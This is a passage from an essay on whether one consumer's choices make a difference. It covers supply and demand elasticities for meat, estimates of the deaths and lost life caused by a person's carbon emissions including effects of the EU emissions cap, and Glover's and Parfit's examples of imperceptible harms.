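*Supply elasticity* is the percentage by which producers change their output when the price changes by 1%. *Demand elasticity* is the percentage by which buyers change their purchases when the price changes by 1%. Demand elasticity is normally negative because people buy less when the price rises, but only its size matters here.

Call the supply elasticity S and the size of the demand elasticity D. Suppose people buy Q chickens a week, one person gives up one of them, and the price falls by a small fraction x. Producers then cut output by S × x × Q, and other people buy D × x × Q more. Once the market settles, farms produce as many chickens as people buy, so the cut in output must equal the lost purchase minus the new ones:

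S × x × Q = 1 − (D × x × Q)

Rearranging gives x × Q = 1 ÷ (S + D). Multiplying both sides by S gives the fall in production:

S ÷ (S + D)

The cumulative elasticity is the amount production falls for each unit a person stops buying. It equals S ÷ (S + D), where S is the price elasticity of supply and D is the size of the price elasticity of demand. If S is 2 and D is 0.6, buying one fewer chicken cuts production by 2 ÷ (2 + 0.6), or about 0.77 of a chicken, and other people eat the remaining 0.23. In a market of a million chickens a week at $10 each, the price would drop by about 1/2,600 of a cent.

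The result is sensitive to supply. These figures keep D at 0.6:

| Supply elasticity | Fall in production per chicken given up |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.94 |
| Unlimited (perfectly flexible supply) | 1 |

In the first row, producers supply the same amount whatever the price, so the price falls until somebody else buys the chicken. Old paintings are like this, and an emissions cap is meant to work the same way. In the last row, producers can make any quantity at the same cost. The price can't stay below that cost, so other buyers get no lasting discount and production falls by the full amount.

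Rose's friend would be right if supply were fixed, or if demand were perfectly elastic, meaning that the slightest discount brought in unlimited new buyers. Perfectly elastic demand isn't believable for meat in general, although it can be true of one brand among several identical ones.

### Why a tiny buyer still counts

One could object that nobody will notice a price change of 1/2,600 of a cent. Even economists usually treat small buyers as *price takers*, who can ignore their own effect on the price.

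Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, show why this assumption fails for someone who cares about total production. They model one consumer and let the number of others in the market grow without limit. If the market doubles in size, the price dip caused by one person buying less halves, but twice as many people react to it, so their combined reaction stays the same. The dip has a negligible effect on the shopper's own budget, but its effect on everyone else's total purchases is still comparable in size to the purchase the shopper gave up.

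*Ethical Consumerism* (Trammell 2024) uses a model with many goods and also finds that consumers who care how much the world produces will generally not want to behave even approximately as price takers.

Real shops don't change prices by thousandths of a cent. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a buyer instead has a small chance of causing an ordinary price change, which many people then respond to. The expected effect should be about the same, for the same reasons as with a butcher who orders by the crate.

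### Norwood and Lusk's estimates

The 0.76 comes from the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, whose book *Compassion, by the Pound* appeared in 2011. *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (Tomasik, 2009) reproduces their estimates for six products from a draft of the book. The third column is what remains for other buyers.

| Product given up | Fall in production | Taken up by other buyers |
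|---|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb | 0.44 lb |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb | 0.32 lb |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb | 0.31 lb |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb | 0.26 lb |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb | 0.24 lb |
| One egg | 0.91 egg | 0.09 egg |

Norwood and Lusk combined estimates of how supply and demand respond to price. They did not measure what happens when somebody becomes a vegetarian, and it's hard to see how anyone could. They thought that the supply of beef responds weakly to price, as does the supply of milk to a lesser extent. In their view, pork producers can adjust more easily, and probably chicken and egg producers can too. Their explanation for cattle is that a calf arrives about a year after a farmer decides to breed a cow, and then needs a long time to grow.

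These estimates are less certain than their two decimal places suggest. Animal Charity Evaluators once put the figure for chicken between 0.06 and 0.7, a range that excludes Norwood and Lusk's estimate. But it later warned that the report containing this range fell short of its current standards. Rose looked for a better estimate and arrived at 0.76.

There is far more evidence about demand than about supply. In the discussion of Rose's question, one participant cites a review of 23 American estimates, which found a demand elasticity for poultry of 0.68 in size, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.92. This figure describes only how buyers react to price, though it is sometimes mistaken for the cumulative elasticity. If the supply elasticity is 2, the cumulative elasticity varies only between 0.68 and 0.82 across that whole interval.

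Bouyssou et al. (2024), in *Food for thought*, later collected more than 50,000 food demand elasticities from 444 studies in 87 countries. Roche et al. (2025) caution that such estimates vary widely with the data and methods behind them. Neither collection establishes how farms respond to price, which matters more. With a demand elasticity of 0.68, a cumulative elasticity of 0.06 would require farms to cut output by only about 0.04% when the price falls by 1%. That might be true over the next two weeks, when the birds are already in the sheds, but it's hard to believe over the next five years.

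### The next few months or the next ten years?

In *Misapplied economics and overwrought estimates* (2015), Timothy Telleen-Lawton argues that Norwood and Lusk's estimates measure the short run. Calves grow slowly, so ranchers can't adjust this year, but someone who gives up beef for life wants to know how far production falls after ranchers have adjusted.

In the long run, the argument goes, farmers can build more sheds at roughly the cost of the existing ones, or let old sheds close. The price then returns to the cost of production, whatever the level of demand. Supply elasticity becomes very large, so S ÷ (S + D) approaches 1. In an earlier post, *How much does consumption affect production?*, Telleen-Lawton therefore recommended assuming that each chicken not eaten reduces production by about one chicken.

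Several readers objected that costs usually rise as an industry grows, because farmers use the best land first, cheap water runs out, and feed gets more expensive. When demand shrinks, the producers with the highest costs drop out and the price stays a little lower, so other buyers permanently buy some of what the first person gave up. Telleen-Lawton agreed that this was a complete argument for expecting production to fall by less than one unit for each unit a person stops buying, but was less confident in it than the reader who made it.

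Costs can also fall as an industry grows, as they plausibly do for computer games. Then, when one person stops buying, the price rises slightly for everyone else, a few more people stop, and production falls by more than one unit. Nobody in the exchange had data showing which pattern fits chicken. But the two sides disagree only over whether production falls by roughly three-quarters of a unit or by one, and neither supports the view that it doesn't fall at all.

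### From the checkout to the farm

In *Against Inefficacy Objections* (2018), the economist McMullen and the philosopher Halteman also expect a long-run effect close to one for one. Their main contribution is to describe how the information travels.

Modern grocery stores record each sale and automatically order replacements. If one regular customer stops buying chicken, the store's orders slow down slightly. The distributor ships chickens in preset bundles, so at some point a delivery arrives a day later than it would have. Large firms control most stages of chicken production and hire farmers on short contracts to raise the birds. These firms track sales across their whole network and match the number of birds and contracts to the rate of sales. Eventually a firm hatches one fewer group of chicks, or a farmer waits longer for the next delivery of chicks.

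McMullen and Halteman estimate how large the smallest adjustment to production might be. A large grower raises about 329,000 chickens a year, or roughly 900 a day. If the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay one grower's delivery by a day, each purchase has about a 1-in-900 chance of changing production by 900 birds. The expected effect is then one bird, before accounting for price effects.

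If one person's decision not to buy a chicken doesn't change the store's order right away, the unsold chicken stays in stock and counts toward the next order or the one after that. Votes don't carry over to the next election in this way.

The same account applies to Budolfson's ranchers, who hardly react to the price of cattle. McMullen and Halteman agree that most farms absorb a fall in price and carry on. The farm that responds is the *marginal* one, which was barely worth running at the old price. Its owner may lose a contract or sell the land to a developer. A competitive industry with thin profits nearly always has some farm in that position, so the market can respond to price even if hardly any farmers do. Many chicken growers have heavy debts and live barely above poverty, so it is easy to believe that a missed delivery could put one of them out of business.

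This explains why supply should respond, but not by how much. McMullen and Halteman acknowledge that accurate studies of long-run supply in these industries don't exist. They rely on general reasons, such as firms' ability to cancel contracts within a year and the other uses for land and equipment. They use "long run" to mean only about six months to a year, which suits chickens much better than cattle.

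McMullen and Halteman also list effects that could make the total larger than one for one. Raising fewer chickens for meat requires fewer breeding hens, and by one estimate 16% of laying hens produce eggs for hatcheries rather than for people to eat. Every customer who buys tofu makes it a little more worthwhile for shops to stock it. Plant-based products should also get cheaper as more people buy them. Apart from the figure for hens, they put no numbers on these effects.

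The philosopher Ted Warfield raises a different worry. Paying a phone bill also supports chicken farms, because phone company employees spend some of their wages on chicken. If purchases throughout the economy are connected in this way, it may seem arbitrary to single out buying chicken. McMullen and Halteman trace $100 spent on a phone bill through wages and food budgets, and find that it adds about 1.6 cents to spending on meat and eggs. Even with the least favorable figures they could find, it adds only $3.45, compared with $100 when the money is spent on chicken directly.

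### European farm policy

Government policy can break this causal chain. When a state buys up surplus meat, the price doesn't fall, because the state buys the meat that the vegetarian would have bought.

A skeptic can argue that European meat producers have little need to react to small changes in demand because government support gives them a safety net. In the 1980s the European Union spent up to 15 billion euros a year subsidizing meat. It later gave up much of this support, partly because the industry no longer needed it, but politicians could bring it back in a crisis. The EU's Common Agricultural Policy still aims to secure a decent standard of living for farmers. A large drop in demand might affect producers, but that would depend on which party wins the fight over farm spending, and no shopper can calculate the odds of that. Norwood and Lusk's figures do not account for such farm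 support.

The skeptic is right that a figure estimated from American prices may not apply to Europe. But subsidies don't necessarily shield farmers from falling demand. A fixed payment per cow encourages farmers to keep more cattle, yet they still earn less when beef gets cheaper, so the least profitable herds are still at risk. Only a policy that props up the price or buys the surplus removes that pressure. McMullen and Halteman note that such programs were once common but governments have largely abandoned them, and that even these programs mostly delayed the response to falling demand, because their purpose was to smooth out bad years.

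A government will also pay for only so much surplus. Even on the skeptic's argument, a deep enough slump would become too expensive to offset. If so, each person who stops buying adds slightly to the cost of the policy and to the chance that politicians drop it. We can't sensibly put a precise number on that chance, but it isn't zero. European policy makes one person's effect on production much harder to estimate, and that effect could be very small while a buying program is running.

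Holding the price steady can instead make production fall by the full amount that one person stops buying. Kaufmann and colleagues consider a government that keeps the consumer price fixed by raising a fee on producers whenever demand falls. Because the price doesn't drop, other shoppers don't buy more. Kaufmann and colleagues don't think this policy is realistic, but they argue that a tax that rises when the price falls would have some of the same effect.

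### "If I don't buy it, someone else will"

If a shopper leaves a package of meat at the counter, someone else will probably buy it. But that customer would otherwise have bought the package behind it, so the store still sells one fewer. The excuse that "someone else will buy it anyway" works only if total sales stay the same, which requires somebody to buy meat who otherwise wouldn't have.

As a claim about prices, then, the excuse says that the cumulative elasticity is zero. If Norwood and Lusk are roughly right about chicken, it's about one-quarter true. A shopper can fairly reduce the estimated harm of buying a chicken by a quarter, which is unlikely to change the verdict. (When one company would replace another, or people use the excuse in experiments, different considerations apply.)

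In October 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues asked each of 2,000 American consumers to consider a change in their own yearly consumption of one of eight goods, such as using 200 gallons of fuel instead of 400, and predict how worldwide consumption would change. On average across the goods, 54% expected it to change by exactly the same amount. Another 38% expected a smaller change, and most of them expected none. Only about one person in seven expected a partial effect, which is what ordinary supply and demand would produce.

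About a quarter of respondents explained why their effect would be reduced. Of these, 38% said that other consumers would make up the difference, and 62% said that they themselves were too small to matter. The second explanation is closer to the inefficacy argument.

These beliefs probably affect behavior. In another part of the survey, people said how much they would pay to reduce their own contribution to problems such as carbon emissions or poor animal welfare. Half of them would pay something if the total fell as a result, but nothing if it didn't. Only 19% valued the reduction equally in both cases.

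Price feedback also leads people who reason about it correctly to buy too much. Suppose everyone values preventing a chicken's suffering at $10, as an impartial planner would. If other buyers take up 23% of any one person's reduction, each person who counts only the actual effect will treat a purchase as doing $7.70 of harm, and will buy somewhat more chicken than the planner would want. Yet if they all agreed to eat one chicken fewer, production would fall by the full amount, because nobody would buy the chickens that others gave up. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that conscientious shopping cannot fully solve such problems, however much shoppers care. People who wrongly believe that each chicken they give up reduces production by one do better in this market, because the mistake leads them to buy less.

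### Switching to something else

That advantage can disappear when people choose between products. If the supply of used coats is fixed, someone who buys one may leave another shopper to buy a new coat, so buying second-hand can still lead to more production even though nobody has to make the used coat. In the model of Kaufmann and colleagues, shoppers who overlook this buy too many used clothes, and a mix of these shoppers and better-informed ones can produce a worse result than either group alone.

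The excuse that other buyers will cancel out one person's choice can be completely true for close substitutes. Suppose green and brown electricity are equally useful and everyone else buys whichever is cheaper. If one household switches to green power, the price of green power rises very slightly and somebody else switches to brown, so the total amount of each stays the same. This depends on other customers not caring at all which kind they buy, or on everyone expecting them not to care, so it is a warning about close substitutes rather than a general law.

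Different kinds of meat are imperfect substitutes. Lusk and Tonsor (2016) found that demand for ground beef, steak and pork chops responds more to the price of chicken breast than demand for chicken breast responds to their prices. So when a vegetarian stops buying chicken and its price falls slightly, some of the people who buy more of it are probably eating less beef or pork.

In a 2025 comment on Rose's question, Michael St. Jules points out that figures such as 0.76 are based on the assumption that only one product gets cheaper, which matters for anyone who gives up several at once. When a person gives up all animal products, chicken, beef and pork get cheaper together, so other shoppers have less reason to switch from one to another. They make up for less of the lost demand for each product, so the published figures are probably too low for a new vegan.

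Changes in feed prices have the opposite effect. Isaacs and colleagues note that lower chicken production makes feed a little cheaper, which slows any further fall in production. Another participant in Rose's discussion adds that cheaper feed also lowers the cost of raising other animals. Giving up chicken may therefore reduce animal farming as a whole by less than it reduces chicken farming. Nobody in that discussion estimated which of the two corrections is larger.

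The effect of giving up a food depends partly on what a person eats instead. If someone replaces a pound of beef with a pound of chicken, beef production falls by 0.68 pounds and chicken production rises by 0.76 pounds, by Norwood and Lusk's figures. A steer yields 570 pounds of beef, so if a chicken yields four pounds of meat, the switch spares about 1/840 of a steer and adds about a fifth of a chicken. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs cattle against chickens, and on whether the buyer was worried about animals or the climate.

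Trammell shows that indirect effects could, in principle, reverse the expected effect of a purchase. Suppose chicken farmers eat chicken mainly because it's cheap, and switch to beef when they can afford to. Buying chicken makes them richer, so they eat less of it. If this effect were strong enough, buying chicken would reduce the amount produced, and someone who wanted fewer chickens on farms would have a reason to buy more. Trammell proves that such reversals can occur in an economy with quite ordinary preferences, but this isn't evidence that they occur in the actual chicken market. The proof is a reason to measure how the market responds instead of assuming it, and perhaps to put some effort into changing the law, since a ban on factory-farmed chicken is very unlikely to increase the supply.

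## How much harm do one person's emissions do?

Sinnott-Armstrong tests moral principles on the example of someone who drives a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday just for fun. He thinks that none of the principles forbids the drive, and that it is governments' duty to deal with climate change. He answers the objection that the drive causes harm by arguing that climate change would be just as bad if the driver had stayed at home.

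Sinnott-Armstrong allows that it is morally better not to waste gas, and that people who do so regularly should perhaps feel ashamed. He denies only that they have an obligation to stop. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the same view against several objections, including that the drive contributes to harm, that its expected value is negative, and that it exceeds the driver's fair share of emissions. They argue that anyone who wants to connect a single drive to the damage has to deal with the "fiendish complexity" of the pathways between emissions and extreme weather.

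Although nobody can follow one car's exhaust through all that, several people have tried to estimate the harm done by a given quantity of carbon dioxide. Their figures are larger than you would expect from the claim that one person's emissions make "no difference".

### Shares and extra tonnes

The simpler method gives each person a proportional share of the total:

(own emissions ÷ total emissions) × total harm

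In *How Harmful Are the Average American's Greenhouse Gas Emissions?* (2011), the philosopher John Nolt put an average American's lifetime emissions at about one two-billionth of the relevant total. He supposed that climate change would kill or seriously harm about 4 billion people over the next thousand years, which works out to two people killed or seriously harmed per American. Nolt summarized the result as "one or two" and called the estimate crude. The 4 billion figure is its weakest part, since nobody knows how people will live centuries from now.

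A proportional share is an average effect, which may differ from the effect one person has, as with the miners in the lift. The two are equal if harm rises in a straight line with emissions. Broome argues in *A reply to my critics* (2016) that this is roughly the case. But if harm rises with the square of emissions, so that E tonnes do k × E² of harm, the average harm per tonne is k × E, while one more tonne adds about 2 × k × E, twice the average.

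The second method estimates the effect of the extra tonne directly. *The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) extends a standard model of the economy and the climate with an equation linking temperature to death rates. It then compares projections with and without extra carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 to estimate the number of additional deaths up to 2100. In a scenario where the world warms by 4.1 °C, a million extra tonnes cause 226 deaths, or one for every 4,434 tonnes.

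Most of those deaths come late in the century. The extra million tonnes cause about 5 deaths between 2046 and 2050, when the world is 2 °C warmer than before industrialization, and about 40 between 2096 and 2100, when it is 4 °C warmer. The added warming does more damage when the world is already hot, so the harm from a tonne emitted today depends heavily on how much everyone else emits later. In a scenario where governments hold warming to 2.4 °C, Bressler finds one death for every 9,318 tonnes.

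The difference between the average and the marginal effect is large here. The hotter scenario has 83 million climate deaths by 2100. At 226 per million tonnes, it would take only about 370 billion tonnes to cause them, which is roughly nine years of the world's current emissions, but the scenario covers eighty years. A proportional share of the 83 million would therefore make a tonne emitted in 2020 look much less deadly than it is in the model. (Part of the gap arises because a tonne emitted in 2090 has only ten years to kill anyone before the count stops.)

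### One long flight

Suppose a long round-trip flight emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per passenger. In the hotter scenario, the expected number of deaths is 2 ÷ 4,434, or about 0.00045, which is one death for every 2,200 trips. In the cooler scenario, it is 2 ÷ 9,318, or about 0.00021, which is one for every 4,700. The UN Environment Programme projected in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 °C of warming, so the second figure may be closer to the truth.

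The uncertainty is much wider than the gap between these scenarios. In the hotter one, Bressler's estimates range from −0.00017 to 0.00068 deaths per tonne, or from −0.0003 to 0.0014 for the flight. The low end is negative because warming also prevents deaths from cold, and on some estimates it prevents more than heat causes. On the other hand, the count includes only temperature-related deaths up to 2100, so it leaves out storms, floods and hunger. It also assumes that the passenger's 2 tonnes are extra. The plane would have flown that day anyway, but airlines plan their schedules around ticket sales, so the reasoning about butchers and crates applies too.

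Deaths are a coarse measure, because losing a week of life is much less bad than losing fifty years. Broome (2023), in *Utilitarianism and climate change*, instead estimates the amount of life lost, working backward from the published results of a large economic study. He gets a total of about 4 hours per tonne across everyone in the world, which he calls very rough. The table applies these rates to four quantities of carbon dioxide. The drive is 60 miles in a car that gets 15 miles to the gallon. The lifetime totals are the ones Broome and Bressler use for an average European and an average American.

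| Source of emissions | Tonnes | Expected deaths, 4.1 °C scenario | Expected deaths, 2.4 °C scenario | Life lost at 4 hours per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday drive | 0.036 | 0.000008 | 0.000004 | 9 minutes |
| Long flight | 2 | 0.00045 | 0.00021 | 8 hours |
| European lifetime | 560 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 3 months |
| American lifetime | 1,276 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 7 months |

In the lifetime rows, the 0.29 for an American is the number of deaths caused by releasing a whole lifetime's emissions in 2020. Real emissions are spread over decades, and the later ones have less time to do damage before 2100. The account of Bressler's study on State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, therefore warns against reading the figure as the number of people each living American is on course to kill.

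The columns are also slightly hard to reconcile. If 4,434 tonnes cause one death and each tonne takes away 4 hours of life, each death accounts for only about two years of lost life on average, or about four in the cooler scenario. Those figures might be right if heat kills mainly the old and frail, but they may also mean that one study's estimates are more pessimistic than the other's.

Economists usually express the harm in money, as the *social cost of carbon*. Broome cites a recent estimate of $185 per tonne, which would make the flight's harm $370 and the drive's about $7. He thinks this is probably a serious underestimate. It leaves out harm to animals and the small chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization. It also counts a death in a poor country as less bad than one in a rich country, because it values lives by what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, and poor people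 can't pay as much.

Baldassare, Lute and colleagues (2025) applied the marginal method to companies in *Even Small Companies Can Save Lives by Reducing Emissions*. For each of 3,084 companies, they subtracted the cuts it had pledged from a projection of world emissions and ran the result through a simplified climate model. They found that over 92% of the companies would each save at least one life by keeping their pledges, and that all the companies together would save 4.4 million. Like Bressler, they counted only temperature-related deaths up to 2100.

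A firm that emits 1,000 tonnes a year and cuts steadily to zero over 26 years avoids emitting about 13,000 tonnes, which would save between one and three lives at Bressler's rates. This makes the estimate by Baldassare and colleagues less surprising, but the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they rely on mortality curves adapted from earlier work by Bressler and others.

### Typhoons in other places

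Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could accept all these averages and still deny that they apply to one drive. Broome calls this view "individual denialism", and his reply to it starts from how unpredictable the weather is. *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023) quotes that reply at length before criticizing it.

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance grows until the weather is completely different from what it would have been. Broome expects a single Sunday drive to make the weather all over the world entirely different in a few decades. Typhoons will form at different times and places, and cholera will break out among different people, so the drive will change who lives and who dies. One person's drive therefore almost certainly makes some difference.

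Chaos alone, though, gives no reason to stay at home. Broome thinks the drive's chaotic effects are about as likely to do good as harm. The expected harm comes from the drive's effect on the climate, which is weather averaged over a long period and is much easier to predict than the weather on any given day. As Broome explains, repeated simulations show that lower emissions now lead to lower average temperatures later.

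An extra tonne of carbon dioxide could have large, unpredictable effects and still do a small amount of harm in expectation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it has a 50.00001% chance of causing 1,000 more deaths and a 49.99999% chance of causing 1,000 fewer. Nobody could ever detect that difference in the odds, yet the expected effect is 0.0002 additional deaths, about what Bressler estimates for a tonne.

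Nefsky thinks a single drive is exactly as likely to prevent harm as to cause it. She draws on Budolfson's point that many other people are also emitting, so the world would reach the same concentration of carbon dioxide without the drive, just imperceptibly later. If the drive changes only the timing, and the chaotic effects of that tiny change are as likely to be good as bad, then the drive's expected harm is zero.

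The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so one tonne brings future warming forward by one 40-billionth of a year, or less than a thousandth of a second. But it brings forward the warming of the whole world. In Bressler's hotter scenario, climate deaths rise from about 100,000 a year to 4.6 million a year at the end of the century. With one extra tonne, by 2100 the world has spent one 40-billionth of a year longer at the high death rate and that much less time at the low one. The difference is 4.5 million ÷ 40 billion, or about 0.00011 deaths per tonne. The argument that one tonne only brings warming forward by a moment was meant to reduce Bressler's figure to zero, but it reduces it by only half.

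Unless somebody else emits less to make up for it, an extra tonne makes the final total of emissions one tonne higher. The eventual warming depends mostly on that total and little on the timing. A skeptic can answer that those deaths would have happened anyway, just after 2100. That would be true if emissions kept adding to the total forever, but they will stop at some point.

Nefsky partly recognizes this, allowing that every drive would have made a difference if world emissions peaked exactly as they crossed a harmful threshold, but she considers such a coincidence highly unlikely. It is unlikely in the same way that a particular chicken sale is unlikely to complete a crate, and the harm would be large in proportion to its improbability.

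Bakshi objects that Broome's argument proves too much. Breathing out also releases carbon dioxide and disturbs the atmosphere, so the argument seems to imply that people should skip a breath whenever they comfortably can. Staying at home on Sunday disturbs the atmosphere too, so driving and not driving both seem wrong by the same reasoning.

Neither point works, because both treat the disturbance as the source of the expected harm. Staying at home changes the weather, but it doesn't raise the average temperature. The carbon in a person's breath came from food, and plants had taken it out of the air not long before. Bakshi thinks Broome can't use this reply, because only expected harm matters to Broome and even one breath must have some expected harm. But expected harm depends on what an act adds to the air overall. Skipping a breath doesn't reduce the carbon in the air overall, because the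 same food would break down sooner or later anyway.

Bakshi has a better objection to how one well-known model calculates the social cost of carbon. The model adds a billion tonnes of carbon to a scenario and divides the extra damage by a billion. People who deny individual harm already accept that a billion tonnes do damage, so the division assumes what they dispute. The simplified climate model that Baldassare and colleagues use has the same problem, since it gives a small output for a small input because its designers built it that way. The answer has to come from the arithmetic that applied to a million chickens, which Broome puts as "only zeros add up to zero". A driver who doesn't know where the world's total will end up should expect the drive to do the average amount of harm.

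### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Even people who accept these estimates may doubt that they correctly tell us what each of us ought to do. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who has a heated pool and goes for Sunday drives, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny apartment, doesn't use air conditioning, and gets around almost entirely on foot, by bike and by public transit. Green keeps her grandmother's old Toyota Camry for occasional drives to the woods to hike, and two years ago she flew to Italy.

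Suppose one of Green's drives emits as much as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure. An expected-value calculation must treat the two drives alike. If the harm outweighs the pleasure, Green acts wrongly when she goes hiking, which Nefsky finds implausible. If it doesn't, Lavish does nothing wrong by driving, and Nefsky concludes that the approach may then give no grounds for objecting to the rest of her luxuries either.

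That last step is too quick, given the estimates above. By those estimates, a Sunday drive takes about 9 minutes of life from other people in total, or does $7 in damage. A pleasant afternoon may well be worth that, in which case it is permissible for both women to drive. A weekend getaway that emits 2 tonnes takes 8 hours of life from other people, or does $370 in damage. The benefits could outweigh the harm for the drive but not for the getaway, so weighing them need not excuse everything Lavish does.

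Nefsky can make the same comparison with flights. If Green's trip to Italy emitted as much as one of Lavish's many trips and was just as enjoyable, expected value reasoning judges the two flights the same. Defenders of expected value might say that Green still deserves far less criticism because she does such things so rarely, but Nefsky answers that Green doesn't seem to be doing anything wrong at all. Defenders might also say that rare treats bring more pleasure. Nefsky answers that this isn't always so, since Lavish may enjoy her drive more for being a weekly ritual, and that it is permissible for Green to drive to the woods even if she could take a two-hour bus ride instead. Judging whole lifestyles doesn't help either, because on the standard version of the theory, a year of Sunday drives can't be wrong unless at least some of the drives are.

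How much this counts against the expected-value approach depends on where the intuition about Green comes from. Nefsky says it rests on the assumption that one flight has only a tiny chance of doing harm, and grants that a strict rule would be reasonable if the chance were fairly high. If every flight to Italy were certain to shorten some stranger's life by 8 hours, Green's frugality during the rest of the year would probably seem a weaker excuse. This case is an imperfect match because it puts the whole loss on one person, but it suggests that the intuition comes mostly from the low chance of harm and only partly from Green's modest living.

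Nefsky proposes an *imperfect obligation*, a duty to keep one's emissions low enough over time. Lavish breaks this duty and Green doesn't, even if no single drive is wrong. This fits how many people already think about flying and driving. The proposal is compatible with the estimates of harm, because 2 tonnes do the same expected damage whoever emits them. But it doesn't specify how low is low enough, and it is hard to see how anyone could settle that without considering how much harm a tonne does.

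### When someone else uses the allowance

All these figures are correct only if a tonne one person avoids emitting stays out of the air. It may not stay out under a binding cap on emissions. The European Union's Emissions Trading System covers power stations, heavy industry, shipping and flights within Europe. Companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU limits how many allowances exist.

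Suppose enough travelers give up flying from Madrid to Warsaw that an airline emits one tonne less. The airline then needs one fewer allowance, the price of allowances falls slightly, and a steelworks or power station buys the spare allowance and emits the tonne instead. Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) conclude in *Moral Consumers and the Environment* that, under a binding cap, extra purchases likewise leave emissions unchanged and raise the price of allowances.

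The EU has partly changed this by cancelling allowances. When companies hold a large surplus of unused ones, the EU auctions fewer and puts the rest in a reserve. Under the rules it adopted in 2023, it cancels whatever the reserve holds above 400 million. A tonne that nobody emits adds one allowance to the surplus, and what happens next depends on how big the surplus is:

- Above 1,096 million allowances, the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year. If the surplus stays that high, about a quarter of the freed allowance disappears after one year, 56% after three and 75% after five.
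- Between 833 million and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in everything above 833 million, so the freed allowance disappears completely.
- Below 833 million, the reserve takes in nothing, and some other company eventually uses the allowance.

The surplus was about 1,150 million allowances at the end of 2024, so a European who cut back around then probably did reduce total emissions, by between a quarter of a tonne and a whole tonne for each tonne avoided. The effect will vanish if the surplus shrinks far enough, and the EU can change the rules. A cut that companies anticipate may even raise total emissions. If they expect demand for allowances to fall, the price drops early and they emit more now, which shrinks the surplus, so the EU cancels fewer allowances.

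The cap has also excluded most long-haul flights so far, and gasoline and home heating will stay uncapped until the EU starts a second cap, planned for 2028. Someone who skips a flight from Paris to New York or a drive in the country therefore doesn't free up an allowance for anybody else to use.

Ordinary price effects still apply there, as they do with chicken. If the supply of oil and the demand for it respond equally strongly to price, only half of the reduction remains, so one person who gives up the drive prevents half the harm shown in the table. The same correction applies to the lives that companies could save. Baldassare and colleagues subtract each company's planned cuts in full from the world's total, but many of those companies are in Europe, where a rival may buy the allowances they no longer need.

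## Can effects too small to notice add up to a harm?

The expected-value reply works for chickens because farms raise whole birds, so some sale must make a real difference. It is not obvious that any single act must make a real difference to pain, thirst or gloomy skies. If a thousand acts each worsen someone's pain by less than that person can feel, perhaps none of them does any harm. In that case, no act has the small chance of a large effect that the expected-value reply relies on. Kagan admits that such cases, if possible, would be a serious challenge to consequentialism.

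### A bean from every plate

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave an early example in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week they come back, but have qualms about doing it again. They notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody gets noticeable pleasure from a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as they did the week before, but each bandit can say that he took only one bean from each person.

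Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) pairs the story with the everyday excuse Glover had in mind. Someone who keeps a heater on during a power shortage may prolong the shortage by a hundredth of a second, and decides that this is too little to matter.

Glover thought people who reason this way confuse two kinds of threshold, which Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain. An *absolute threshold* is a sharp boundary, such as the vote that wins an election, and votes beyond it change nothing. A *discrimination threshold* is a limit on what people can detect, and acts below it still contribute to the result. Glover's *principle of divisibility* therefore counts each such act as a fraction of a detectable harm instead of as zero. Each bandit took a hundredth of a lunch a hundred times, which adds up to one lunch, the same amount he took the week before.

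The bandit example is hard to dispute, partly because we can count the beans. But the villagers mind the hunger rather than the missing beans, and a bandit could still ask whether losing one bean made any particular villager hungrier. Dividing the harm evenly also gives only an average, and losing the last few beans may be much worse than losing the first few.

### The harmless torturers

In *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gives an example about pain. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. The victim can't feel the effect of any single turn but is in severe pain by the end of the day. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain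 perceptibly worse.

The Drops of Water is the same case with a benefit instead of a harm. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, from which the men will get equal shares. Each pint gives every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Parfit assumes that once the men are going to get a tenth of a pint each, none of them could notice a thousandth more. No donor gives one man a whole pint, because no man would go without if that donor held back.

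The five mistakes of the chapter's title are:

1. Crediting each person with an equal share of what a group achieves.
2. Assuming that an act's own effects are the only effects that can make it right or wrong, and ignoring the effects of a set of acts it belongs to.
3. Ignoring very small chances when they could affect very many people, or when people take them very many times.
4. Ignoring very small effects on very many people.
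5. Ignoring imperceptible effects on very many people.

Imperceptible effects are different from very small ones. A torturer who says that nobody felt the difference is ignoring imperceptible effects. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus, and delays a thousand other people by two seconds each, is ignoring effects that are very small but can be measured with a stopwatch, so there is no puzzle about how they add up to 33 minutes.

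Parfit rejects blaming each torturer for an equal share of the total harm, because the same method gives the wrong answer about the trapped miners. The mistake of ignoring small chances is relevant only if pain rises in jumps. We need to consider sets of acts only if an imperceptible change can't itself be a harm, because then the only remaining complaint against a torturer is about what the torturers do together.

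### A thousand steps to agony

Kagan simplifies the case to one victim and a machine with a thousand switches, each controlled by a different person. With every switch off, the victim feels nothing. With every switch on, the victim is in agony. It is then possible to argue as follows:

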